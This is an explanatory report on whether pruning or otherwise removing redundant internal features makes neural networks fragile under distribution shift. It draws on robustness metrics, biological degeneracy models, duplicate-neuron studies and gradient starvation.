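# Does removing redundant internal features make neural networks more fragile under distribution shift?

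## What redundancy and fragility mean in a neural network

A neural network is a program that computes its answers using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Trained networks usually contain more parts than their task seems to need. Engineers delete some of those parts to make networks smaller and faster, and some researchers train networks to have less internal overlap so that people can understand them. Researchers disagree about whether these changes make a network more fragile, especially on data unlike its training data, partly because "redundancy" and "fragility" each have several meanings.

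Machine learning inherited two opposed views of redundancy, which Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025) trace in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*. Information theorists since Claude Shannon have treated repetition in a code as wasted capacity, while neuroscientists came to see overlapping neural responses as a source of fault tolerance.

### Layers, activations and features

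A neural network works in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these results, and the layer's activations are its results for a given input. A layer with 1,000 neurons turns each photograph into 1,000 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mix of neurons.

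A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as one such direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal requirement that raising or suppressing a feature should change the network's behaviour to match. If someone finds a "stripe" direction in an image classifier, for example, turning it up should move the output towards "zebra". They also warn that a direction found this way may be only one of several representations of the same concept.

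### Four kinds of overlap

Suppose an image classifier that recognises zebras has two copies of a stripe detector. These duplicate neurons carry the same information and differ only by noise. If the noise in each copy is independent, averaging their outputs halves the noise variance. The second copy doesn't help in any other way. For example, if mud covers the stripes, both detectors fail.

A stripe detector and a mane detector are a different case. Both predict "zebra", but a classifier that already uses the stripes may gain nothing from the mane on clean, well-lit training photographs. The mane is then a weakly relevant feature, meaning that it predicts the answer but adds nothing on the training data once the other features are present. It helps a great deal when mud hides the stripes. Biologists use the word "degeneracy" for a similar arrangement, where structurally different parts do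 the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. An extra feature can also do harm. Dry grassland in the background predicts zebras in safari photographs but misleads in a zoo, so keeping every predictive feature doesn't automatically make a network safer.

A backup component contributes more when another component is switched off. For example, a detector in a late layer might add little to the zebra score while the main stripe detector works, but much more once an experimenter switches the main detector off. A duplicate, by contrast, contributes the same amount whether or not its twin is active. Backups are easy to miss with ablation, the practice of switching off a component to see what changes. Ablating the backup alone has almost no effect, and ablating the main detector alone understates how much the intact network relied on it, because the backup compensates. One form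 of this compensation is the hydra effect, which Barez and colleagues list among the reasons why locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

Redundancy gives a layer spare features, whereas superposition lets it represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents this as a hypothesis about how a layer with thousands of dimensions could hold millions of concepts. The zebra classifier might store "stripes" and "fire engine" in overlapping directions, which works because the two almost never appear in one photograph. The overlap causes interference, so when a fire engine does appear, the reading for stripes changes slightly too.

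*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for using the word "superposition". The feature directions must overlap, and some single procedure must still read each feature back to a stated accuracy. A neuron that responds to several concepts is not enough to meet the first condition, because rotating the axes of the space can produce such neurons while the feature directions stay at right angles. Superposition also provides no spare copies. Deleting a direction that two concepts share can damage both, whereas deleting a duplicate leaves its concept in place.

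A single redundancy score can hide these differences. Effective rank, for example, estimates how many independent directions a layer's activations use. It is the exponential of the entropy of the shares of total variance along each principal direction. Bi and colleagues divide this by the number of dimensions and subtract the result from one to get a redundancy score. Two neurons with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 have an effective rank of about 1.22 and a redundancy of about 0.39. These values are the same whether the neurons are two noisy copies of a stripe detector or a stripe detector and a mane detector that happen to respond to the same training photographs. Telling the two cases apart requires pictures with one of the cues missing.

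### Three kinds of fragility

The most familiar kind of fragility is a loss of accuracy under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A classifier trained on safari photographs, for example, might be given drawings of zebras, or photographs taken in fog or at night. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish natural shifts, which use unmodified images from another source, from synthetic ones, such as added noise or artificial fog. They tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. A compressed network that stays accurate on artificially blurred images may therefore still do badly on new photographs.

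Adversarial vulnerability is weakness to small input changes chosen to cause an error. Given a picture of a zebra, an attacker with access to the network computes how to change each pixel to lower the zebra score fastest, takes a small step, and repeats this a few dozen times while keeping every pixel close to its original value. The final picture can look unchanged to a person while the network classifies it as a toaster.

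The remaining kind of fragility is sudden failure when internal parts are lost, with no change to the input. Its opposite is graceful degradation, a gradual loss of performance as parts fail. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) states as a theorem that networks degrade gracefully if trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. However, its experiments used hidden layers of just ten neurons.

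The damage from removing weights from a large language model depends heavily on which weights are removed. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cite earlier work that removed 30–50% of the weights of pretrained models without retraining. They then set between one and six specific weights to zero in each of five language models, and all five became drastically worse at predicting text. In Mistral-7B, zeroing a single weight cut accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Zeroing two of the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect, so size alone does not identify the critical weights. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, selected weights by multiplying each weight by the slope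 of the model's error with respect to it. Masking about 1,500 of the selected weights, or half a part per million of the model's total, brought LLaMA3.2-3B's scores close to zero on most of their tests.

### Why strength in one does not carry over

An adversarial attack searches among small changes to one image for the one that does the most harm. A distribution shift changes images much more, but not in a direction chosen to fool the network. Losing weights changes the network's computation and leaves the images as they are. Training that moves the boundary between "zebra" and "horse" away from the training images therefore helps against attacks on those images, but it may not help with images far from them.

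Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 image classifiers and found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to either new visual domains or image corruptions. They scored each kind of robustness as a share of the model's accuracy on clean images. Across 19 models, a long modern training recipe raised the adversarial score from 0.12 to 0.47 but lowered the score on new domains from 0.52 to 0.31 and the score on corrupted images from 0.50 to 0.06. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, scored higher than standard counterparts on new domains (1.00 against 0.56) and lower under attack (0.10 against 0.18), though the second difference is statistically weak. Part of their advantage on new domains probably comes from training data that already included drawings and similar images.

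The same separation may hold for individual features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature that a tiny adversarial change can flip is not necessarily brittle to noise, blur or compression. The relation between adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift can also vary. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on attacked images hurt robustness to distribution shift, but reports counterexamples when the attacks are small.

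A network's tolerance of internal damage can differ from both. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits using attacked images. It kept about 91% accuracy under a strong attack, but it lost accuracy sooner than a normally trained network as they set more of its weights to zero. This evidence is thin because the results varied widely. With 40% of the weights zeroed, accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs.

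### Two meanings of "effective robustness"

A model's raw score on shifted data reflects both its robustness and its general skill. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5. Effective robustness, which has two definitions in use, is meant to correct for this by judging out-of-distribution accuracy (on shifted data) relative to in-distribution accuracy (on held-out data like the training data).

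The ratio form divides out-of-distribution accuracy by in-distribution accuracy. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses it and describes it as the fraction of a model's skill that survives the shift. The residual form, which Taori and colleagues introduced, starts from a baseline of ordinary models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, showed that the two accuracies are strongly correlated across many models and shifts, with exceptions that include some synthetic corruptions and a set of tissue images. Where the correlation holds, researchers can fit a line, usually after converting each accuracy to the logarithm of its odds. Effective robustness is then the distance above that line:

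$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))$$

Here $\beta$ is the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line predicts for a model with the given in-distribution accuracy.

The two forms can disagree. Take an invented shift that multiplies an ordinary model's odds of a correct answer by 4/9, so that the line passes through 60% → 40% and 90% → 80%, and two invented models:

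| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Ratio | Line predicts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 40% | +5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 0.84 | 80% | −4 points |

Model A has the better residual. Model B has the better ratio, largely because it is more accurate to begin with. Even two ordinary models exactly on this line would have ratios of 0.67 and 0.89.

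The ratio and residual forms disagree on real models too. Across a set of image models in Ponnock's study, the correlation between training length and effective robustness was +0.98 in the ratio form and between −0.56 and −0.85 in the residual form, depending on the baseline models. The two forms agree when models have equal in-distribution accuracy, because both then rank them by out-of-distribution accuracy alone. Matching in-distribution accuracy is therefore the cleanest way to compare a network before and after something has been removed.

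Each form can mislead. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the paths of moving objects, warns that a weak predictor can degrade little because its performance was already poor. A classifier that guesses at random between "zebra" and "horse", for example, gets a perfect ratio of 1. The residual depends on the choice of baseline and test set. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that the apparent advantage of some vision-language models shrank once they controlled for accuracy on several in-distribution test sets instead of one. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) note in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that a model can be well above the line and still have low accuracy on shifted data, as Model A does.

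For an intervention such as pruning, Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that the intervention causes. They want both relative robustness and the distance above the line to be positive, because one can be positive while the other is negative. For example, on one test of consecutive video frames, models trained to resist attacks averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the relative robustness of one common architecture averaged −8.5 points.

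### How overlap is removed

Pruning deletes weights from a network. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, often those closest to zero, and structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Engineers often retrain the network afterwards to recover lost accuracy. A rule like "delete the smallest weights" does not distinguish a duplicate stripe detector from the only mane detector.

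Low-rank approximation replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights has about 4.2 million entries, while two factors of width 8 together have about 33,000. The approximation keeps the directions in which the table has the most effect and discards the rest. It can merge exact duplicates without loss, but it may also discard a faint signal that matters only for unusual inputs.

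During training, sparsity penalties add a term to the objective, for instance one proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favors setting many of them to zero. If stripes and mane predict the same label but stripes predict it slightly more strongly, the solution that minimizes the objective tends to use the stripes alone.

Training for interpretability is meant to produce networks that people can understand, ideally with monosemantic features, each of which responds to only one concept. Barez and colleagues cover versions that impose sparsity on features, weights or attention, the mechanism by which a network moves information between positions in its input. Other interpretability tools only analyse a finished network. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set.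 It removes nothing from the original network unless researchers feed its output back in.

To answer this report's question, we need to specify which overlap is removed, how it is removed, and what the network might be fragile to. Ponnock's study includes an experiment that specifies all three. The overlap was in attention, with different patches of an image drawing on the same few places. A training penalty reduced this overlap by as much as half the difference between two standard ways of training the model. At matched in-distribution accuracy, Ponnock detected no change in accuracy on four natural distribution shifts. The models were small and classified only 100 kinds of image, and the overlap concerned where the network attends rather than which features it has.

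## How biological systems stay robust through overlapping parts

Much of the case for keeping overlapping parts comes from biology. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished redundancy, in which identical parts do the same jobs, from degeneracy, in which different parts share only some of their jobs. Either can let a system survive the loss of a part. They found degeneracy at many levels of biology, from the genetic code to the nervous system, and proposed that it makes living things robust and able to evolve.

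### Examples from cells and nerves

In *Degeneracy*, Whitacre and Bender (2009) give the pacemaker cells of jellyfish as an example of redundancy. A jellyfish has several of these cells, and all generate the same swimming rhythm, so losing one has little effect. But a toxin that stops one would probably stop them all, because identical cells have the same weaknesses.

In a later opinion paper, also titled *Degeneracy*, Whitacre (2010) describes two cases where the parts differ. Cells can break down glucose through glycolysis, which mainly supplies energy, or through the pentose phosphate pathway, which also supplies material for making DNA. Each pathway can substitute for the other, but their overall effects on the cell differ. Yeast has a family of adhesin genes, whose proteins make cells stick to things. These proteins usually have separate roles as the yeast develops, but they can do each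 other's jobs when the cell makes them in different amounts.

Degeneracy can also occur between whole circuits. A small group of neurons in a crab produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles in the stomach. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, reproduces two computer models of this circuit that fire in almost the same pattern, although their ion channels and synapses have very different strengths. A drug that blocks one type of channel could disrupt one circuit and leave the other unaffected. In real animals, warming disrupts the rhythm in some individuals but not in others. Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions can therefore differ in what they tolerate, much as two image classifiers with equal test accuracy might differ in accuracy on photographs taken in fog.

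The zebra classifier's stripe and mane detectors fit the full definition of degeneracy only if they also have separate jobs. They might, since stripes help identify tigers and manes help identify lions. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, distinguish degeneracy from a simpler case, in which parts share a single function but respond differently to circumstances. They compare the simpler case to ensembles in machine learning, where several models vote on one answer. Parts with several jobs can also link the spare capacity of otherwise unrelated tasks.

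### Measuring overlap by disturbing the parts

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman quantified the distinction in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999) using mutual information, the number of bits that one set of signals gives about another. Mutual information alone cannot show which signal influences which, so they injected independent random noise into chosen components of a simulated network and measured how much of that variation reached the outputs.

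Let $X$ be a system of $n$ components, $O$ its outputs, and $MI^P$ the mutual information under this kind of perturbation. Redundancy is the information that the components carry when perturbed one at a time, added up, minus the information they carry when perturbed all together:

$$R(X;O) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI^P(X_j;O) - MI^P(X;O)$$

If several components have the same effect on the output, the sum counts that effect several times, so redundancy is high. The degeneracy measure extends the comparison to groups of every size. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give it as:

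$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[ \langle MI^P(X^k;O) \rangle - \frac{k}{n} MI^P(X;O) \right]$$

The angle brackets denote an average over groups of $k$ components. The term after the minus sign is the group's proportional share of the whole system's influence. Degeneracy is high when small groups can influence the output much more than their proportional share.

A made-up example shows how the two scores behave. Six components drive some yes/no outputs. Perturbing a component flips it or leaves it alone with equal probability, and an output flips when an odd number of its components have flipped. Perturbing any one component then sends exactly one bit to the outputs, but the designs differ in what larger groups can do:

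| How the six components drive the outputs | Bits from all six | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drives its own output | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All six drive a single output | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Three pairs of copies, one output per pair | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Three drive one output each, and three drive a different pair of outputs each | 3 | 3 | 4.3 |

The bottom two designs have the same redundancy score, but they don't tolerate damage equally well. In the last design, any four of the six components can still control all three outputs independently. In the design with pairs of copies, losing both members of a pair leaves one output that no remaining component can change. That design still gets a fairly high degeneracy score, because the formula has no term for whether the components are structurally different. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a system contains different parts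 that can do the same job.

Tononi and colleagues compared simulated neural systems with different wiring. Degeneracy was low when each element affected the output independently, and also when many elements affected it in the same way and had no independent effects. It was high when many elements could affect the output in similar ways but also had independent effects. Networks that the researchers selected for high degeneracy also scored high on a measure of complexity, which is high when a system's parts are both specialised and integrated.

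It would be hard to apply these measures to a modern neural network. Kocaoglu and Alexander worked with networks of ten on/off nodes. A network of 100 such nodes has $2^{100}$ possible states, and they conclude that calculating degeneracy this way is infeasible even for moderately sized networks. The score can also be misleading. In their deterministic networks, measured degeneracy rose as they cut connections, apparently because isolated nodes stopped varying and the measure could not distinguish a dead node from a robust one. When they made every node occasionally flip at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as expected. Some networks had negative scores, which have no clear biological meaning.

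### Networked buffering

Whitacre and Bender proposed a mechanism, networked buffering, by which partial overlap could protect a whole system. Suppose a system has nine agents (cells, proteins or workers), three for each of tasks A, B and C. Demand then changes to two agents for A, two for B and four for C. One A agent and one B agent have nothing to do, but C is one agent short.

Now each agent can do two tasks, with three agents each for AB, BC and CA. All three BC agents and one CA agent do C. The other two CA agents do A, two AB agents do B, and one AB agent is left over. AB agents cannot do C, but they help indirectly by taking over B, which frees the BC agents to do C. Chains of reassignment like this can make spare capacity for one task useful for an unrelated one.

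This comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents in the second group are also more versatile. Whitacre and Bender therefore gave two tasks to every agent in both of their designs and varied only the pattern of overlap. A small version has eight agents and four tasks. The redundant design has four AB agents and four CD agents. The degenerate design has two each of AB, BC, CD and DA. In both designs, four agents are capable of each task. There are 165 ways to divide eight units of demand among the four tasks:

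| Eight agents | Demand patterns they can meet |
|---|---|
| Two each for A, B, C and D, one task per agent | 1 of 165 |
| Redundant: four AB, four CD | 25 of 165 |
| Degenerate: two each of AB, BC, CD and DA | 65 of 165 |

Versatility raises the number of demand patterns the system can meet from 1 to 25, and partial overlap raises it to 65. But the redundant design can meet six patterns that the degenerate one can't. For example, if demand is 4 for B and 4 for C, the redundant design can meet it, but the degenerate design fails because its two DA agents can do neither task. Redundancy does well when demand shifts only within the pairs that the designer chose.

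### Simulated genes and proteins

Whitacre and Bender compared redundant and degenerate designs in a simple model of genes and proteins. Each simulated organism had 16 proteins and 8 traits. Each protein could contribute a total of ten units, divided between two traits, and each trait could receive contributions from four proteins. The redundant version had groups of identical proteins, while in the degenerate version any two proteins had at most one trait in common. Both versions started with the same total functions and fitness.

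When a mutation disabled a gene, the remaining proteins could redistribute their activity. If fitness stayed within 5% of its original value, the program counted the new set of genes as viable and explored further mutations from it, for 300,000 steps in each of 50 runs. Biologists call the resulting web of viable gene sets a neutral network (unrelated to neural networks). Its size measures how many combinations of damage the organism can survive. The degenerate organisms typically had about 660 viable gene sets and the redundant ones about 280.

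The difference was much larger in evolvability, which Whitacre and Bender defined as the number of distinct phenotypes (sets of trait values) one mutation outside the neutral network. The count was about 1,900 for degenerate organisms and 90 for redundant ones. Giving the redundant organisms extra genes made them more robust but barely more evolvable, so robustness alone did not produce the variety of phenotypes.

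However, calling this count "evolvability" overstates what it measures. The original organism already met every demand, and mutations could only remove functions, so all 1,900 phenotypes fell short in that environment, though some might be useful in another. Whitacre and Bender acknowledge that degeneracy increases the number of ways a system can fail. Part of the gap also follows from the design, since disabling any one of several identical proteins has much the same effect.

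In the later paper, Whitacre and Bender tested whether chains of reassignment caused the extra robustness. They repeated the mutation experiment but let only proteins that shared a function with the lost ones change what they did. The redundant organisms were exactly as robust as before. The degenerate organisms lost roughly half of their robustness, which made them about as fragile as the redundant ones. This is good evidence for the mechanism within the model, because the restriction blocked the chains and changed nothing else.

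Most of the individual adjustments in these chains were small, and Whitacre and Bender point out that such changes are hard to detect. An experimenter who looked for one protein that took over from the missing one might not find one, even though many proteins had each helped a little.

### A simulated fleet of vehicles

Whitacre and Bender mention that they were also testing the idea in strategic planning. One test used a simulated fleet of military vehicles. Each vehicle could do two types of task and divided its time between them. An evolutionary algorithm improved a population of 30 fleets over thousands of generations, scoring each fleet on how well it met demand in ten scenarios. In some runs, the algorithm could only produce redundant fleets, in which any two vehicles had either the same abilities or none in common. In others, it could also produce vehicles whose abilities partly overlapped.

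When demand shifted only between fixed pairs of tasks, redundant fleets reached the best possible score, and degenerate fleets sometimes fell slightly short. The researchers then tested the same fleets on new scenarios. When demand still shifted within the same pairs, redundant fleets often remained perfect but occasionally did very badly, while degenerate fleets had more even losses across scenarios. When demand could shift between any tasks, both kinds of fleet got worse, but the redundant ones got much worse. The eight-agent example shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

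In other runs, demand shifted freely from the start, and the researchers replaced all the scenarios after 3,000 generations. Degenerate fleets improved faster than redundant ones both before and after the change. Allowing only 20% of the vehicles to depart from the redundant design was enough to bring a considerable gain. However, degenerate fleets could take considerably longer to settle on which vehicles should do what, and the model left out the expense of developing more types of vehicle.

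The fleet's advantage shrank as the training scenarios became more alike. It disappeared when vehicles could not change their tasks in response to a scenario, and redundant and degenerate fleets then evolved to the same poor performance.

### How far the analogy goes

According to Whitacre, it is unknown whether degeneracy is a primary source of robustness in biology. Gene-deletion studies suggest that responses spread over many different genes account for a large share of organisms' tolerance of mutations, and that duplicate genes cannot explain all of it. But degeneracy is only one possible cause of such responses. Whitacre and Bender note that about half of the robustness in their model was non-local, similar to an estimate for yeast, but a match on one rough figure is weak support for a model with 16 proteins and no gene regulation. Whitacre and Bender also say that much degeneracy in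 nature probably arose without being selected for.

*Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* warns that researchers can misread results from animals that lack a gene, because the animals' bodies continually compensate. If an animal seems normal without a gene, that doesn't show that the gene did nothing before. Researchers who ablate parts of a neural network face a similar problem. Degeneracy also doesn't make every part dispensable. Bernard notes that some genes have no substitute, and similarly, zeroing a single weight ruined Mistral-7B.

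Trained networks are more like organisms than like ordinary machines in how their parts can share functions. Whitacre, following Edelman and Gally, observes that engineers usually give each component a single job and remove overlaps so that cause and effect are easy to trace. Nobody assigns jobs to the neurons of an image classifier, and training can leave one neuron contributing to several answers and several neurons contributing to the same one, which makes degeneracy possible.

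But organisms evolved under changing temperatures, new diseases and damage to their own parts. Standard training uses one data distribution and keeps all of the network's parts working, so it does little to protect a weakly relevant feature such as the mane. Such a feature may survive anyway as a by-product, but this needs to be measured. Training on more varied data should help, just as more varied scenarios increased the advantage of degenerate fleets.

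Organisms can also reassign their parts during life, whereas a network's weights usually stay fixed after training. The fleets that could not reassign vehicles suggest that fixed weights could remove the benefit of overlap altogether. But a network with fixed weights still has some flexibility, because its activations depend on its input. If a later layer adds up evidence from stripes and mane, the mane can still identify a zebra whose stripes are muddy. Some language models even compensate when researchers switch off one of their parts. However, a network can only use the connections that training left in place. If the mane detector has no influence on the answer, it won't help until someone retrains the later layers.

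Extra abilities are also always harmless in these models. Every protein or vehicle that can do a task does it equally well, and at worst it goes unused. The simulations have no equivalent of a misleading feature, such as using a grassland background to recognize a zebra that is in a zoo.

Despite these caveats, removing an exact copy of a feature should hurt performance on shifted data less than removing a different feature that predicts the same answer, provided that the different feature is reliable under the shift and the network uses it. The loss may appear only on data where one of the cues is missing. If the network has a useful feature but makes little use of it, the feature should help mostly after retraining on some shifted data. The fleet results suggest this, since the degenerate fleets improved faster after the scenarios changed.

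The size of the effects in these models does not carry over to neural networks, so they are no reason to expect that a network with varied features will survive twice as much damage or get half of its robustness from distant parts. The models are also no guide to adversarial attacks, because the simulations disabled genes and shifted demand at random rather than searching for the most damaging change.

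## Duplicate neurons and the extra features that training leaves out

The biological models suggest that under distribution shift, a network loses little performance when exact copies of a feature are removed, but more when it loses a different feature that predicts the same answer. Trained networks often contain many copies. Different features for the same answer are harder to get, because ordinary training does little to develop a second feature once the first one works.

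### Copies in the last layer

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for duplicate neurons in the last hidden layer of image classifiers, which feeds directly into the output. They kept a random subset of the layer's neurons, set the rest to zero and measured the error without retraining, repeating this for 500 random subsets of each size.

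One network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had 512 neurons in this layer. About 100 of them, chosen at random, were enough to classify almost all of the training images correctly. Telling odd from even handwritten digits took about 50 neurons out of 512, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, took about 200 out of 1,024. Above these sizes, a linear regression on the chosen neurons also predicted the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. The CIFAR-10 layer therefore holds about five groups of neurons, each with the full set of features plus its own noise, though an individual neuron need not have a duplicate.

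Test error also fell as groups of neurons grew, much as averaging repeated measurements reduces error. Doimo and colleagues used an ensemble of 20 networks to estimate the lowest error they expected from unlimited width. The gap between a group's error and that estimate was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so quadrupling the neurons halved the gap. In groups too small to fit the training data, the error fell faster because each added neuron still brought new information.

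The copies appeared only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training images. A larger dataset can make zero training error hard to reach. When Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, it misclassified about 8% of them even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. They found no copies in that layer, and half of its neurons could not reproduce the full layer. Copies seem to form only when a network has capacity left over after fitting its data, so a model trained on very broad data may have few of them.

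In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and kept a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) on those neurons to recognize the CIFAR-10 classes, and its accuracy was within 5% of that of a probe on the full layer. This looks like the opposite of what Doimo and colleagues found for the same kind of network, but the two results are compatible. Doimo and colleagues tested groups of neurons on the original 1,000 classes with the original output weights, while Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for an easier task.

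The number of dispensable neurons varied with the task. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of ResNet50's neurons for CIFAR-10 or for 37 breeds of cat and dog, 50% for CIFAR-100, but only 20% for 102 kinds of flower. A neuron that is redundant for recognizing trucks may be necessary for telling flowers apart. This matters for distribution shift because people who remove "redundant" neurons can usually judge them only on the original task.

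The overlap mostly depended on the layer's width and on what the network had learned. In a version with only eight neurons in the last layer, probes needed almost all of them. Adversarial training increased the overlap. Dropout at rates from 10% to 80% during the original training hardly affected it, and neither did a penalty on correlations between neurons.

Nanda and colleagues found that as they dropped neurons, accuracy fell mainly in a few classes, making it more unequal across classes as measured by the Gini index, a measure of inequality. The probes' predictions also became more uniform. In a ten-class task, an average loss of five points could mean that one class loses 50 points and the others lose nothing, so the average alone can make removing neurons look safer than it is.

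### What extra copies can and cannot do

A short calculation shows how much copies help. Suppose each of $k$ stripe detectors reads the true signal plus an error $e_i$ with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two detectors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, so the error of the average has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right) = \frac{k s^2 + k(k-1)\rho s^2}{k^2} = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

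If the copies' errors are independent, averaging ten copies leaves 0.1 of the original variance. If their correlation is 0.5, ten copies leave 0.55, and no number of copies can bring it below 0.5. At that correlation, going from one copy to two removes more noise than going from ten to a thousand.

A distribution shift that affects every copy in the same way survives the averaging. Take an invented detector that answers "zebra" when its reading is above zero, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each copy. Fog lowers the average reading of all the copies together:

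| Average reading on zebra pictures | Errors with one detector | Errors with ten, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (clear air) | 2.3% | almost none |
| 0.5 (light fog) | 31% | 6% |
| −0.5 (thick fog) | 69% | 94% |

Copies help in light fog because they reduce the noise, and the weakened signal still favors the right answer. In thick fog they lower accuracy, because a single detector was sometimes right by luck and reducing the noise makes that less likely. Removing duplicates can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat on mildly shifted data, but keeping them doesn't protect against a shift that stops the feature itself from working.

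Doimo and colleagues suggest that a network's ability to hold several independent copies is a fair proxy for its quality and robustness. Their experiments support the link to quality for test images like the training images. They did not test shifted data, and the calculation gives a reason to doubt that the link to robustness holds in general.

### Why training stops at one good feature

A second, different feature could help in thick fog, but training often fails to produce one. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted evidence into a score $z = a \cdot \text{stripes} + b \cdot \text{mane}$, where a high score means "zebra". The usual training objective, cross-entropy, gives each zebra picture a loss of $\log(1+e^{-z})$. At each step, training changes the weight on the mane in proportion to

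$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\log(1+e^{-z}) = \frac{\text{mane}}{1+e^{z}}$$

and the weight on the stripes by the same formula with "stripes" on top. At the start $z$ is 0, and the factor $1/(1+e^z)$ is 0.5 for both. Stripes are easier to detect, so their weight grows faster and soon drives up the score of nearly every zebra picture. At $z = 4$ the factor has fallen to 0.018, and at $z = 6$ to 0.0025. The factor is the same for both features, so the mane's weight stops growing as well, although the mane predicts "zebra" as well as it ever did.

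In this one-layer model, the mane keeps a small weight. A deep network may hardly learn to detect a mane at all, because its earlier layers must learn to do so from a training signal that passes through that small weight.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and demonstrated it with photographs of cats and dogs. The experimenters brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, trained a standard network on them, and tested it on the unaltered photographs. The network had learned to use brightness alone because brightness already separated the two classes, even though the training pictures also contained all the usual differences between cats and dogs.

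Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analyzed when this happens. They proved a result for networks so wide that their output is approximately linear in their weights, with two classes and two features. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of the features in the training data and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to the second one. If the first feature is stronger and the two are coupled, meaning that they occur to some extent in the same examples, then

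$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0$$

The stronger the first feature is, the less the network learns about the second. Both conditions are common in real data, so researchers should expect some starvation whenever they train with cross-entropy. Starvation does the most harm when one feature is much stronger than the other.

Pezeshki and colleagues also showed that a small change in the data can trigger this problem. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on points in a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap along that axis, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the training points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not correct this, but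 penalizing large output scores did, because it kept the strong feature from pushing the scores so high.

*Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024) argues that a feature survives ordinary training only if it still lowers the training error when all the network's other features are available. By definition, a weakly relevant feature does not, so it is lost. The paper calls this the implicit sparsity bias of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time.

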